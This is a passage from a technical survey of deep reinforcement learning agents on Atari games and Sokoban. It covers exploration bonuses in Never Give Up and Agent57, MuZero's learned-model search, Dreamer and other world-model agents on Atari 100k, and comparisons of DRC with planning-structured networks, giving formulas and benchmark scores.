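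To calculate this bonus, the program stores a summary f(x) of each screen in the current game and compares the new screen with its nearest neighbours in that memory:

r_game = 1 / (√(Σ K(f(x), fᵢ)) + c)

K is close to 1 for nearly identical summaries and close to 0 for very different ones, so the sum approximates the number of earlier visits. With four nearly identical entries in memory, the bonus is about 0.5. The constant c, set at 0.001, prevents division by zero.

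The summaries come from a network trained to predict, from two consecutive screens, which action the agent took between them. Details that the agent can't influence don't help with this prediction, so training does little to encode them in the summaries. In a test maze whose walls changed colour at every step, an agent with these summaries explored each branch before turning back. With untrained summaries, the agent earned its bonus by moving back and forth between two squares, because the changing colours made each visit look new.

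The lifetime part is an RND error, rescaled so that an average screen gives α = 1:

i = r_game × min(max(α, 1), 5)

An error two standard deviations above average makes α equal to 3 and triples the bonus. The factor never falls below 1, so the agent never completely stops exploring.

A permanent exploration bonus could distort the final policy, so Never Give Up trains 32 policies at once in a single network built on R2D2. Each policy has its own bonus weight β, from 0 to 0.3, and its own discount factor. The policy with β = 0 is trained only on the game's score and is the one used in tests. It benefits from what the shared network learns through the exploratory policies.

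Never Give Up averaged 8,400 points on *Pitfall* and was the first agent to achieve a positive average on the game without demonstrations, hand-made features or restored states. The agent crossed 14 rooms before receiving its first reward. Training took 35 billion frames per game, or over 18 years of play. The agent beat the human reference on 51 of 57 games but failed on *Skiing* and *Solaris*. It also scored lower than R2D2 on some easier games, such as *Breakout*, where it scored 533 points against R2D2's 838.

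### Agent57

Never Give Up gave all 32 policies equal time, although *Breakout* needs little exploration and *Pitfall* needs a great deal. Agent57 gives each actor a bandit, an algorithm for choosing among options with unknown payoffs. The options are policies, each with its own β and discount, and the highest discount is raised to 0.9999. Before each game, the bandit picks a policy at random half the time. Otherwise it picks the one with the best recent scores, after adding a bonus for policies it has seldom tried. It uses only scores from the last 160 games, because the policies keep changing as they learn.

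The bandit chose settings for each game separately, so one setting no longer had to suit them all. On *Skiing*, it soon selected mostly high discount factors. On *Gravitar*, it mostly selected exploratory policies with short horizons at first and moved to longer horizons later.

Agent57 also uses separate networks for the two kinds of reward:

Q = Q_game + βQ_novelty

Badia and colleagues illustrate the need for separate networks with an empty room containing one coin, which ends the episode when the agent takes it. To maximise points, the agent should go straight to the coin, but to maximise novelty, it should visit every other square and avoid the coin. A single network had trouble learning both policies as β, the weight on novelty, grew. In *Surround*, a game with a similar conflict, Never Give Up did no better than random play, but using separate networks brought it close to the best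 possible score.

In 2020, Agent57 became the first deep reinforcement learning agent to pass the human reference on all 57 games. It passed 51 of them within 5 billion frames, or about two and a half years of play. *Skiing* came last, after 78 billion frames, or about 41 years. Badia and colleagues compared it with these agents:

| | Agent57 | R2D2 | Never Give Up | MuZero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
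| Games above human reference | 57 | 52 | 51 | 51 |
| Mean | 4,766% | 4,622% | 3,422% | 5,662% |
| Median | 1,933% | 1,936% | 1,360% | 2,382% |
| 5th percentile | 117% | 50% | 64% | 0.03% |

The 5th percentile reflects the few hardest games for each agent. MuZero, which plans with a learned model, had high averages but learned essentially nothing on its worst games. R2D2's median was level with Agent57's, but it fell well short of the human reference on its worst games. Adding a bandit to R2D2, without a novelty bonus, raised its mean to 5,462% and its median to 2,358%, both higher than Agent57's, and it exceeded the human reference on 54 games. The novelty bonus therefore seems to have helped on the last few games while lowering the average somewhat.

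Two details make the result less impressive. Agent57's scores are the highest averages reached during training, not those at the end. Ecoffet and colleagues also object that its tests did not use sticky actions, which made its conditions easier than theirs. They say Go-Explore reached the same milestone at effectively the same time, but it trained networks only on the 11 games that earlier methods had not solved or that were hard to explore, while Agent57 trained on all 57 with one set of settings.

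### The same milestone in fewer frames

Kapturowski, Campos and colleagues (2022), in *Human-level Atari 200x faster*, rebuilt Agent57 as MEME, which passed the human reference on all 57 games within 390 million frames, or about 75 days of play, compared with 41 years for Agent57. The median game needed 35 times fewer frames than with Agent57, and *Skiing* needed 721 times fewer. Results with sticky actions were similar, which weakens the objection that such agents depend on a predictable emulator.

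MEME's most important change to Agent57 was in how it uses the target network. Agent57, like DQN, takes its training targets from this older copy of the network, which delays the spread of new information. MEME takes them from the current network instead and uses the old copy to decide which updates to skip. It skips an update if the current estimate is already too far from the old one and the update would push it further away. Suppose the old estimate is 5, the allowed distance is 1 and the current estimate is 6.4. MEME skips an update towards 8 but accepts one towards 4. Replacing this mechanism with ordinary targets reduced performance more than any other ablation.

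MEME also learns more from the same amount of play. It trains all its policies on all the experience collected, whereas Agent57 trained only the policy that had collected it. It divides each error by that policy's typical error so that policies with large values don't dominate training. Its multi-step returns continue past actions that are only slightly worse than the best one, so rare rewards affect the estimated values of earlier moves sooner. The highest-valued action can change from one update to the next, so a separate output learns a smoothed version of the policy.

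After the usual 200 million frames, MEME was above the human reference on 54 games, against 49 for a version of MuZero trained on as many frames. Its median score was lower, at 848% against 1,006%, but its 5th percentile was higher, at 100% against 28%. Kapturowski and colleagues tuned MEME's settings on eight games that included *Montezuma's Revenge*, *Pitfall*, *Skiing* and *Solaris*, so the results on those four do not show how it performs on unfamiliar games. *Montezuma's Revenge*, *Pitfall* and *Private Eye* were still among the last games that MEME learned, because it had to play them a very large number of times before it found anything useful to learn from.

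## Learned world models and learning from little play

Even MEME needed up to 75 days of play per game to match a human tester who had practised for about two hours. Model-based agents can learn from less play because they can try moves in a world model, a learned predictor of the game's next state and reward. The predictor is usually a neural network, but language models can also write one as program code.

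Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020), in *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, distinguish two uses of a learned world model. In decision-time planning, the agent uses the model to choose its next move. In background planning, the model generates experience in place of the game, and a policy trains on that experience. The best-known Atari examples are MuZero, which searches before every move, and Dreamer, which trains on play imagined by its model.

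### MuZero's three networks

DeepMind's AlphaZero had reached superhuman level at Go, chess and shogi by searching through future positions, but it relied on a perfect simulator of the rules, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* points out. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, replaced the simulator with a learned model. Their agent, MuZero, has three networks:

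- representation: s⁰ = h(o₁, …, oₜ)
- dynamics: rᵏ, sᵏ = g(sᵏ⁻¹, aᵏ)
- prediction: pᵏ, vᵏ = f(sᵏ)

The representation network h turns the observations o so far into a hidden state s⁰, a block of numbers. The dynamics network g takes a hidden state and an action a, and returns the expected reward r and the next hidden state. The prediction network f gives a probability p for each action and an estimate v of the value. The agent simulates k future steps by applying g repeatedly.

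In Atari games, h receives the last 32 colour images, at 96 × 96 pixels, and the last 32 actions. The hidden state is a 6 × 6 grid with 256 numbers per square. Training only requires these numbers to support correct predictions of rewards, values and good moves, not to contain enough information to redraw the screen, so the model can ignore a decorative background. Earlier world models that predicted whole screens used much of their capacity on such details.

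### How the search chooses

Before each move, MuZero runs a Monte Carlo tree search. The tree starts with the current hidden state, and each of 50 simulations adds one new state to it. A simulation begins at the top of the tree and at every state follows the action with the highest value of

Q̄(s, a) + c · P(s, a) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a))

Here Q̄ is the average return so far after taking action a, rescaled to between 0 and 1, and P is the probability the prediction network gave that action. N(s, a) is the number of times simulations have taken action a from state s, and N(s) is the total for all actions from s. The factor c grows very slowly with the number of visits and is about 1.25 in searches of this size.

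Suppose 16 simulations have passed through a state with two actions. Left has 13 visits, an average of 0.6 and a network probability of 0.7. Right has 3 visits, an average of 0.5 and a probability of 0.3. Left scores 0.6 + 1.25 × 0.7 × 4/14 = 0.85, and right scores 0.5 + 1.25 × 0.3 × 4/4 = 0.875. The next simulation goes right, even though left has the higher average so far, because right has had far fewer visits.

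When a simulation reaches an action that the search has not yet tried from that state, the dynamics network produces the new state and the prediction network evaluates it. MuZero then adds the predicted rewards along the path to the discounted value of the new state, and uses the total to update the average value of each action on the path. After the last simulation, it picks its real move according to how often the search visited each action.

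### What MuZero learns from

The search also supplies training targets. To train the networks, the program takes a stretch of recorded play, encodes its first situation with h, and applies g to the next five actions that the agent really took. At each step it compares three predictions with what happened:

loss = Σₖ [error(reward) + error(value) + error(policy)], for k = 0 to 5

The formula also includes a small penalty on large weights. The reward target is the reward the game gave. The policy target is the share of visits each action received in the search, so an action with 30 of 50 visits gets a target of 60%. The value target is a ten-step return, which combines the rewards from those steps with the value the search found for the situation at the end.

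The search usually improves on the policy network's first guess, and training moves the network's guesses towards the improved ones. The next search then starts from a better guess.

### MuZero's Atari results

With 20 billion frames per game, MuZero reached a median of 2,041% and a mean of 4,999%, though Badia and colleagues later listed higher figures for it. Schrittwieser and colleagues reported that the recurrent agent R2D2 had reached 1,921% and 4,025% with 37.5 billion frames. MuZero beat R2D2 on 42 of 57 games, including *Ms. Pac-Man*, where it scored 243,401 against R2D2's 42,282 and the human tester's 6,952.

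MuZero failed completely on some games that need exploration or long-term credit assignment, scoring 0 on *Montezuma's Revenge* and doing worse than random play on *Skiing* and *Solaris*. Search can't guide an agent towards a reward that its model has had no chance to learn about.

A second version, MuZero Reanalyze, used only the standard 200 million frames. It searches recorded situations again with the latest networks, which gives better training targets without more play. It also trains on each recorded situation an average of about 2 times, compared with 0.1 times for the original. Its median score was 731%, against 231% for Rainbow. All of these tests used no-op starts or human starts, without sticky actions.

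### What the search contributes

Schrittwieser and colleagues tested how much MuZero depends on its search. On *Ms. Pac-Man*, they replaced the search-based training with Q-learning and kept the network size and amount of training the same. The agent learned more slowly and ended with a much lower score. After training, however, MuZero played Atari games well even when it followed its policy network with no real search. Increasing the number of simulations to about 100 per move raised scores slightly. Further increases didn't help on Atari, but much longer searches continued to improve its play in Go.

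Hamrick and colleagues examined the question more closely on eight tasks: *Ms. Pac-Man*, *Hero*, a small maze game called Minipacman, Sokoban, Go on a 9 × 9 board and three simulated movement tasks. Full MuZero solved 97% of the Sokoban levels, a puzzle for which other researchers had designed special planning networks. The team then limited where the agent could use its search. These are median scores across the tasks, with an untrained network at 0% and full MuZero at 100%:

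| Where the agent used the full search | Score |
|---|---|
| Nowhere (one-step look-ahead for the training targets) | 46.7% |
| Choosing moves during training | 66.7% |
| Calculating the training targets | 68.5% |
| Both of these | 90.3% |
| Both of these, and choosing moves in the tests | 100% |

Search therefore helped mostly during training, by producing better targets and leading the agent into more useful situations to learn from. Searching during tests made a large difference only in Go and Acrobot, a task of swinging up a jointed pendulum.

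Agents still learned reasonably well in every domain, including Sokoban and Go, when their searches were limited to two steps. Hamrick and colleagues suggest that many popular test environments, perhaps even Sokoban, do not require much sophisticated planning. Alternatively, the value network may already contain the results of many earlier searches, which a short search can draw on.

When the trained agents searched with 625 simulations per move, their median score was 4.7 percentage points lower than with the usual number, possibly because errors in the learned model build up over long imagined sequences. Replacing the model with a perfect simulator raised the median by only about 2 points. It more than doubled the score on *Ms. Pac-Man*, but there the simulator also gave the agent information that the player can't see, such as when the ghosts will stop being edible.

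The value network was another source of error. Hamrick and colleagues replaced the tree search with breadth-first search, which examines every action, including those to which the policy network gives a low probability. Scores fell sharply, even with the perfect simulator. In Sokoban, five simulations tried each of the five actions once, but choosing the one with the highest estimated value was much worse than following the policy network. The agent had rarely made bad moves in training, so its value estimates for them were unreliable.

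### New mazes

Hamrick and colleagues tested the common expectation that an agent with a world model copes better with unfamiliar situations because it can plan instead of relying on habits. They trained agents on 5, 10 or 100 Minipacman mazes and then gave them new ones. Searching with the learned model raised scores very slightly up to 125 simulations per move, after which they fell sharply. Searching with the perfect simulator helped more, especially for agents trained on few mazes, but scores levelled off far below those of an agent trained directly on such mazes.

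Even with a perfect model, the search still depends on the value and policy networks, which did not work well on the new mazes. If they had, it is unclear how much the agent would still need the model. This experiment shows that adding search to an agent is not enough to make it generalise, but it covers only one small game, and planning may help more elsewhere. *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models* (2021) starts from the same position and treats MuZero as a strong baseline "with clear room for improvement".

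### Dreamer: training on imagined play

In *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models*, Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues (2020) estimated that training MuZero on one game would take more than two months on a single graphics processor. Their agent, DreamerV2, ran on one graphics processor and did not use search. It learned a world model from recorded play, trained a policy entirely on sequences generated by that model, and used the policy in the real game to record more play.

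DreamerV2's model keeps a compact summary of the game, called the latent state, with two parts:

- memory: hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, zₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁)
- current details, inferred from the screen xₜ: zₜ ~ q(zₜ | hₜ, xₜ)
- current details, guessed without the screen: ẑₜ ~ p(ẑₜ | hₜ)

The symbol ~ means a random sample is drawn from a probability distribution. Suppose an enemy is equally likely to enter from the left or the right, so the memory h can't determine which will happen. Once the screen shows the enemy on the left, z records that fact, while a good guess ẑ would give each side a probability of 50%. In DreamerV2, z consists of several variables, each with a fixed set of possible values, whereas the first Dreamer used continuous numbers.

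Other parts of the model use h and z to redraw the screen and to predict the reward and whether the game has ended. Training reduces the errors in all of these, along with the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the distributions for z and ẑ. Reducing this divergence trains the model to predict the next state, but it also pulls z towards the prediction, which could harm learning early on, when predictions are poor. The program therefore adjusts the prediction four times as strongly as it adjusts z.

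To train the policy, the program starts from latent states from real recordings. An actor network picks an action, the model predicts the next latent state and reward, and this repeats for 15 steps, or about a second of play at four frames per step. This stage needs no images, so one graphics processor can run 2,500 imagined sequences in parallel.

Fifteen steps are too few to include most of the consequences of a move, so a critic network estimates the return beyond the end of the sequence. The target for each step is

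Vₜ = rₜ + γₜ[(1 − λ)v(ẑₜ₊₁) + λVₜ₊₁]

with λ = 0.95. The rewards come from the model, v is the critic's estimate, and the last V in the sequence is simply that estimate. The formula blends multi-step returns of different lengths. The discount γₜ also comes from the model and falls towards zero if it predicts that the game is about to end. The actor then learns by policy gradient, much as in A3C, except that the experience is imaginary.

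Hafner and colleagues tested DreamerV2 on 55 games with sticky actions and 200 million frames per game. Its median score was higher than the human reference and the median scores of Rainbow and IQN, the leading model-free agents trained on a single processor. It was the first agent to reach that level by learning its behaviour entirely inside a separately trained world model. The result is not directly comparable with MuZero Reanalyze's 731%, which came from 57 games without sticky actions.

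Danijar Hafner and colleagues followed DreamerV2 with DreamerV3 in 2023. DreamerV3 used the same settings for Atari games and for quite different tasks, although it still trained a separate network for each game. It also did well with far less play.

### Two hours per game

The standard test of learning from little play is Atari 100k, with its 26 games. At four frames per decision and 60 frames per second, the allowance of 100,000 decisions per game comes to

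100,000 × 4 / 60 ≈ 6,667 seconds, or 1.85 hours.

The agent gets 400,000 frames of play, which is about as long as the human tester practised and one five-hundredth of the usual 200 million frames. The comparison with the tester is still uneven, because a person already knows what a ball, a ladder or a monster is, while the agent starts from random weights. The 26 games leave out some of the hardest, including *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Pitfall*.

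Łukasz Kaiser and colleagues introduced the test in 2019 with an agent called SimPLe. Its world model predicted the next screen pixel by pixel, and PPO trained a policy inside that model. SimPLe's scores on the 26 games, which Schrittwieser and colleagues reprint, work out to a mean of 33% and a median of 13%.

Weirui Ye and colleagues built EfficientZero on MuZero in 2021. MuZero's model learns only from rewards, values and search results, which carry little information when the agent has played for just two hours. EfficientZero also trains the dynamics network to make its predicted hidden state match the one that the representation network produces from the real next screen. The model can therefore learn from every recorded step, even one that earned no points. EfficientZero reached a mean human-normalised score of 194% and a median of 109%, a large improvement on earlier methods.

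Agents can learn from little play without a world model. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind, Mila and the Université de Montréal presented BBF ("Bigger, Better, Faster"), a model-free agent. According to The Decoder, it averaged above human level after two hours of play per game, though it did not beat the human tester on every game. Across 55 games, it performed about as well as systems trained on 500 times as much data. BBF used a much larger network than earlier agents of its kind, and Kim (2026), in *Probing the Impact of Scale on Data-Efficient, Generalist Transformer World Models*, names the network's size as a main reason for its efficiency. BBF's mean score was about 225%, higher than EfficientZero's, and its median was about 92%.

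Researchers have also tried many kinds of world model without search. DIAMOND (2024) generates each new screen by diffusion, the technique behind many image generators. Diffusion starts from random noise and removes it in stages, which preserves small visual details. In the comparison by Peng and colleagues, DIAMOND averaged 132.5 points on *Breakout*, where leaving out the ball ruins the prediction, against 26.9 for DreamerV3. But on *Bank Heist*, DreamerV3 scored 1,019 and DIAMOND 20. DIAMOND is also slow to train.

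STORM (2023) and TWISTER (2025) use transformers, the type of network behind large language models, to predict the next latent state. Simulus (2025) turns each screen into a series of discrete symbols, called tokens, and predicts those. Peng and colleagues also trained Simulus to predict which parts of the image are about to change. Their program labels these changes by checking whether a pixel's brightness departs from its recent pattern. The extra task directs the model towards moving objects rather than the static background. The resulting agent, EASimulus, raised the average score on *Breakout* from 153 to 237. When the team removed the part that predicts changes, the mean score over six games fell by about 40 percentage points.

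These are the scores on all 26 games:

| Agent | World model | Search at each move | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimPLe (2019) | Yes | No | 33% | 13% |
| EfficientZero (2021) | Yes | Yes | 194% | 109% |
| BBF (2023) | No | No | 225% | 92% |
| DreamerV3 (2023) | Yes | No | 125% | 49% |
| DIAMOND (2024) | Yes | No | 146% | 37% |
| TWISTER (2025) | Yes | No | 162% | 77% |
| Simulus (2025) | Yes | No | 161% | 74% |
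| EASimulus (2026) | Yes | No | 182% | 77% |

The figures for DreamerV3 and TWISTER are averages of published game scores reprinted in *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (Lu, Xia and colleagues, 2026). Those for DIAMOND, Simulus and EASimulus come from Peng and colleagues, who ran Simulus and EASimulus themselves. Small differences in the table mean little, because the papers differ in their code, number of runs and testing procedures. For instance, when Peng and colleagues tested another version of DreamerV3, they got a mean of 115% and a median of 58%. They report that EASimulus sets a new record and is the first model-based agent with an interquartile mean above 100%, but their comparison leaves out agents that search, such as EfficientZero.

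A few games also account for much of the means. *Boxing*, *Breakout* and *Krull* together contribute almost half of EASimulus's mean of 182%, and EASimulus beat the human tester on only 12 of the 26 games. TWISTER's published score of 22,234 on *Gopher* contributes nearly a quarter of its mean, but when Lu and colleagues trained TWISTER again, it scored 1,817 on that game.

### Freezing the world model

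Lu and colleagues tested whether a policy's success in the real game, after training on imagined play, shows that the world model has captured how the game works. They trained five agents on *Pong* with the Atari 100k allowance and then froze each agent's final world model. Inside each frozen model, they trained a new policy from scratch with that agent's own learning method. The new policy had no contact with the real game until it was tested on 20 games of *Pong*.

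The average scores, on a scale from −21 to 21, were:

| Agent | Original policy | New policy from the frozen model |
|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | −5.5 | −20.9 |
| DIAMOND | 19.7 | −9.6 |
| TWISTER | 17.7 | −13.3 |
| Simulus | 20.8 | −11.6 |
| STORM | 18.7 | −21.0 |

Random play scores about −20.7, so the new policies from DreamerV3 and STORM had learned nothing useful. The other three had learned something but still lost heavily, whereas the same agents' original policies won almost every point.

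To find the models' errors, Lu and colleagues had a separate PPO agent, trained on real *Pong*, play inside each frozen model. Sometimes the ball vanished, reversed direction in mid-air or bounced wrongly off a paddle, and sometimes a paddle disappeared or failed to respond to the controls. The pictures looked consistent when the original policies played inside their own models, because each policy had developed together with its model and seldom led it into situations that exposed its errors.

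The team repeated the frozen-model test on all 26 games for four of the agents. They left out DIAMOND because each game would have taken more than two weeks on their graphics processor, compared with about seven hours for DreamerV3. The new policy scored lower than the original on 23 games for DreamerV3, 22 each for TWISTER and Simulus, and all 26 for STORM. The drops varied widely. With Simulus, the score fell only from 31.6 to 30.8 on *Freeway* but from 8,220 to zero on *Kangaroo*.

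STORM's new policies scored zero on half the games. One was *Crazy Climber*, where random play earns more than 10,000 points, so the policy had probably settled on a useless action. This suggests that a low score can come from failed policy learning as well as from a bad model. Lu and colleagues also trained each policy only once per game, but chance is unlikely to explain drops across four agents and so many games.

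### Why a flawed model can still help

In normal training, the agent keeps returning to the real game. If the policy learns to exploit an error in the model, such as a ball that vanishes before it can be missed, this fails in real play, and the new recordings help correct the model. A policy trained inside a frozen model can exploit the error indefinitely. Lu and colleagues suggest that the model mainly provides extra variations on the agent's recent experience, which help improve the current policy even if the model could not replace the game.

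They tested this idea by freezing the model partway through training while the policy continued to learn. If constant correction is essential, this should hurt performance. It did for DreamerV3 and DIAMOND, and less clearly for TWISTER. Simulus was unaffected, and the results for STORM followed no clear pattern, so constant correction can be only part of the explanation.

Another possible cause is the ball's size. It covers only a few pixels, so a model that redraws everything else correctly can lose the ball at almost no cost to its training score. Lu and colleagues added a separate penalty for errors in the ball's part of the image:

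extra loss = (sum of squared errors on ball pixels) / (number of ball pixels)

They trained models with and without this penalty on the same recordings, froze them, and trained policies on the images they generated. The penalty raised the average *Pong* score by 5.8 points for DreamerV3, 8.6 for DIAMOND, 12.0 for TWISTER and 11.7 for Simulus. STORM stayed at −21, perhaps because its main fault was responding poorly to the controls. The gains may be slightly inflated, because the team chose the strength of the penalty by comparing results on the same test. Even the best of these policies averaged −1, and the method requires someone to identify the important object in advance.

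Kim had more success with frozen models, but under easier conditions. Kim first trained an expert PPO agent on each of the 26 games for hundreds of millions of steps. The expert then recorded 100,000 steps per game, choosing many random actions at the start and very few by the end. A transformer learned a world model from these recordings, and a new PPO agent trained entirely inside it, with a separate network predicting the rewards. In the real games, the new agents reached a median of 77% on a scale where random play is 0% and the expert is 100%.

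This result shows that a frozen model can be good enough to train a competent policy. It is not an Atari 100k score, because the recordings included expert play that took far more than two hours to learn. The recordings covered both clumsy and skilled play in every game, whereas an agent learning from scratch collects many of its 100,000 steps before it can play well. This difference in data may explain part of the gap between the two studies, though their models and learning methods also differed.

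### One model for many games

All these agents learned a separate world model for each game. A shared model might save memory and reuse what the games have in common, but the games' images and rules differ so much that training on one can interfere with learning another. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mixture-of-World Models*, found that STORM failed to learn effectively when they simply trained it on all 26 games with an input identifying the current game.

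The model has both shared and specialised parts. Several image encoders serve different groups of games. For each game, a selector chooses a few "expert" transformers from a larger pool, and one transformer shared by all games combines their outputs. To form the groups, the program first trains a common model for a while and measures how each game would change its weights. Games that would change the weights in similar directions then share an encoder.

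The combined agent had a mean score of 110.4% on Atari 100k, slightly below the 114.2% of 26 separate STORM agents that Zhang and colleagues trained themselves. (STORM's published scores average about 127%.) It took up 973 megabytes, about half of the 1,978 that the separate agents needed. It did not learn any faster, since it still had 100,000 decisions in every game. It also received a label for the current game and played only games it had trained on, so the result doesn't show that it could learn a new one more easily.

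Kim found that, with one model per game, the effect of model size on predictions depended on the game. Larger models predicted unseen recordings better on 12 games and worse on 6, including *Breakout* and *Ms. Pac-Man*. On another 6, small models did as well as large ones. On *Pong* and *Q\*bert*, medium-sized models did worse than small ones, but the largest did best.

Kim also trained one transformer on all 26 games. Once this shared model was big enough to fit its training data, making it larger, up to about 1.2 billion weights, improved its predictions or left them unchanged on every game. According to Kim, the variety of games prevents the model from memorising the details of any one set of recordings. However, single-game models of equal size made more accurate predictions in the four games that Kim compared directly. Kim trained policies only inside the single-game models, so it is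 still unknown whether the shared model's predictions are accurate enough to teach an agent to play.

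## Learning to solve Sokoban with and without a built-in planner

After training, MuZero still played Atari games well without search. Sokoban looks like a harder test for an agent that doesn't look ahead, because a wrong push may be impossible to undo. From 2016 to 2018, researchers designed several networks with built-in planning machinery. In 2019, a general-purpose network with no such machinery outperformed those it was tested against.

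### Imagined rollouts

The Imagination-Augmented Agent (I2A), which Weber and colleagues presented in 2017, simulates several short futures before every move. A simulated future is called a rollout. To choose one move, I2A does the following:

1. It takes each of the five possible actions in turn and asks a learned simulator, a convolutional network, for the next screen and the reward.
2. It feeds the predicted screen back into the simulator to imagine further steps. A small network, the rollout policy, picks the later actions.
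3. A recurrent network, the rollout encoder, processes each rollout from its last step to its first and turns it into a short list of numbers.
4. It joins the five lists together and adds the output of an ordinary convolutional network that receives only the real screen. This is the model-free path.
5. A final layer turns all of this into a probability for each action and a value estimate.

With five rollouts of five steps each, the agent makes 25 predictions per move. Training also teaches the rollout policy to imitate the full agent, so the imagined games resemble the ones the agent would play.

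The encoder sets I2A apart from a conventional planner. Such a planner would add up the predicted rewards and choose the action with the highest total, so a wrong prediction leads directly to a wrong move. I2A instead learns from experience how much of a rollout to use, and it can learn to ignore rollouts altogether.

After a billion steps of training, I2A with five-step rollouts solved 85% of levels. A standard model-free network solved under 60%, and an enlarged one with slightly more weights than I2A solved 70%. These figures average the best three runs of each agent, so they slightly overstate typical performance. Longer rollouts increased the share of levels solved, with diminishing returns. With fifteen-step rollouts, I2A solved over 90% but was much slower.

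Weber and colleagues checked that the gain came from the simulator and not just from a bigger network. When they replaced the simulator with one that only returned the current screen, the amount of computation stayed the same but the agent did far worse. I2A did slightly better with a poor simulator that made boxes vanish or appear twice than with the accurate one, a difference they put down to chance. With the accurate simulator, a version that added up predicted rewards instead of using the encoder was only about as good as the standard network, and it failed badly with the poor one.

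I2A also needed much less simulation than a conventional search. It used about 1,400 simulated steps per level to solve 87% of levels, while a Monte Carlo tree search with a perfect simulator and a learned value network used 25,000. However, I2A's simulator first had to be trained on up to 100 million frames from a partly trained model-free agent. Even counting those frames, I2A was ahead of the standard network after about 300 million.

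### Networks shaped like planning algorithms

Other designs of the time built the steps of a planning algorithm into the network and let reinforcement learning fill in the details.

The value iteration network (VIN, 2016) imitates repeated use of the Bellman equation. It keeps a map R of rewards and a map V of values, with one number for each square of the board, and repeats

Qₐ ← Wₐ ∗ [R, V], then V ← maxₐ Qₐ

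Here ∗ is a convolution and Wₐ is a small learned filter for action a. Each repetition spreads values to neighbouring squares, so a goal gradually affects values across the whole board. This suits a maze, where only the player's square changes. On 32 × 32 mazes, Guez and colleagues found that VIN solved 80% after a million steps, compared with 3% for an ordinary convolutional network. In Sokoban, the value of standing on a square also depends on where the boxes are, which a single map of squares doesn't naturally represent.

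ATreeC (2017) builds a small search tree inside the network. It predicts the result of every possible sequence of actions up to a fixed depth and passes the values back to the root. The depth has to be small because five actions give 125 sequences of three moves. Guez and colleagues tried depths of two and three, far fewer than the around 50 moves that levels take.

MCTSnets (2018) copies the structure of Monte Carlo tree search but learns how to carry out its steps. It solved 84% of similar Sokoban levels. However, it learned by imitating an expert's moves instead of by trial and error, so its score isn't directly comparable with the others.

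### A network that repeats itself

The Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC) of Guez and colleagues is a stack of ConvLSTM layers, with no simulator, search tree or map of values. An LSTM is a recurrent network with a memory that it can keep, erase or add to at each step. In a ConvLSTM, that memory has the shape of an image, and convolutions update it. On a 10 × 10 Sokoban board, each layer stores 32 numbers for every square, so it can keep information about a box at the box's position.

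DRC(D, N) has D layers and runs the whole stack N times before each move. If iₜ is the encoded image of the board, sₜ₋₁ is the memory left over from the previous move and f is one pass through the stack, the new memory is

sₜ = f(f(… f(sₜ₋₁, iₜ) …, iₜ), iₜ), with f applied N times

Every pass uses the same weights and receives the same board. In DRC(3,3), the best all-round version, nine layer updates take place before each move. Within a pass, layer d computes

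- c ← F ⊙ c + I ⊙ tanh(W ∗ x)
- h ← O ⊙ tanh(c)

where c is the layer's memory, h is its output and ⊙ multiplies two grids entry by entry. The input x combines the board, the layer's own previous output and the output of the layer below. F, I and O are gates, grids of numbers between 0 and 1 that the layer also computes from x. F sets how much of the old memory to keep, I how much new information to add, and O how much to pass on. If one entry of the memory is 0.8, F is 0.9, I is 0.5 and the new information is 0.4, the entry becomes 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.92.

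The filters cover 3 × 3 squares, so each layer update carries information only one square in each direction. Nine updates are enough to carry it across the board. DRC also passes information by feeding the top layer's output back to the bottom layer for the next pass, and by giving each layer averages and maximums taken over the whole board. Removing the averages and maximums slowed early learning but did not lower the final score.

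The network is trained by ordinary actor-critic learning, using IMPALA with 200 actors. It learns only from rewards and is not trained to predict the next board.

### What the planning structure was worth

Guez and colleagues trained DRC and six other networks on the unfiltered Boxoban levels and tested them on levels they had not seen:

| Network | Built-in planning structure | Weights (millions) | Solved after 20 million steps | Solved after 1 billion steps |
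|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRC(3,3) | None | 2.0 | 80% | 99% |
| ResNet | None | 52.6 | 14% | 96% |
| Convolutional network | None | 2.1 | 25% | 92% |
| I2A, 15-step rollouts | Simulator and rollouts | 7.8 | 21% | 84% |
| Flat LSTM(3,3) | None | 2.2 | 5% | 74% |
| ATreeC | Search tree | 3.3 | 1% | 57% |
| VIN | Value iteration | 0.06 | 12% | 56% |

A ResNet, which is a deep convolutional network with shortcuts between its layers, did better than every network with built-in planning. So did DRC and even the plain convolutional network. Size doesn't explain this, since the plain convolutional network has about as many weights as DRC and far fewer than I2A.

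The flat LSTM has the same three layers and three passes as DRC but solved only 74% of the levels, so repetition alone doesn't explain DRC's performance. Unlike DRC, the flat LSTM first compresses the board into a list of 200 numbers, which loses the layout.

I2A scored 84% in the rerun, below the 90% reported in the original paper, probably for two reasons. Weber and colleagues generated new levels throughout training, so their agent had no fixed set of levels to overfit. They also trained the simulator beforehand, whereas in the rerun it learned alongside the agent. Guez and colleagues mention a score of 88% as a sign of overfitting. They call it test performance, but this contradicts their table, so it is presumably the score on the training levels.

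Researchers may tune their own method more carefully than its rivals. Here the team tried 102 combinations of settings for VIN on Sokoban and averaged the five best runs, and it treated ATreeC similarly. Although this favours VIN and ATreeC, both finished more than 40 points behind DRC. These comparisons are stronger evidence than the one with I2A, because the training conditions in the I2A and DRC papers differ.

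The team compared three ways of dividing nine layer updates between depth and repetition. A single layer run nine times did worse than DRC(3,3), which runs three layers three times each. Nine different layers run once each learned more slowly than DRC(3,3) but ended at about the same level. When both the nine-layer network and DRC(3,3) were trained on the medium levels, the nine-layer network solved 94% of them after a billion steps, against 91.5% for DRC(3,3). It then solved 80% of the hard levels. With up to two billion steps, the best results were 99% on unfiltered levels, 95% on medium and 80% on hard.

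With hardly any changes to its settings, DRC also set records on three of five Atari games that the team chose because they seemed to involve planning.

### Time to think

A tree search usually plays better if it has longer to search. Guez and colleagues looked for the same effect in DRC by forcing trained networks to do nothing for up to ten steps at the start of each level. The board didn't change during these thinking steps, but the network kept making passes over it. For DRC(3,3), ten steps add 30 passes.

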